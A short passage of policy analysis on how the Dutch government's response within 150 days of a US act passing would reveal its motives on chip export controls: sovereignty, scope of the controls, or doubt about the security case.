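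If the act passes, the Dutch government's response over the following 150 days would be better evidence of its motives than anything so far. A government concerned mainly about sovereignty would try to negotiate its own controls that Washington could accept as equivalent. One concerned mainly about scope would hold out for exemptions, especially for servicing and for factories that make older chips. One that no longer believed the security case would have reason to loosen its existing controls.
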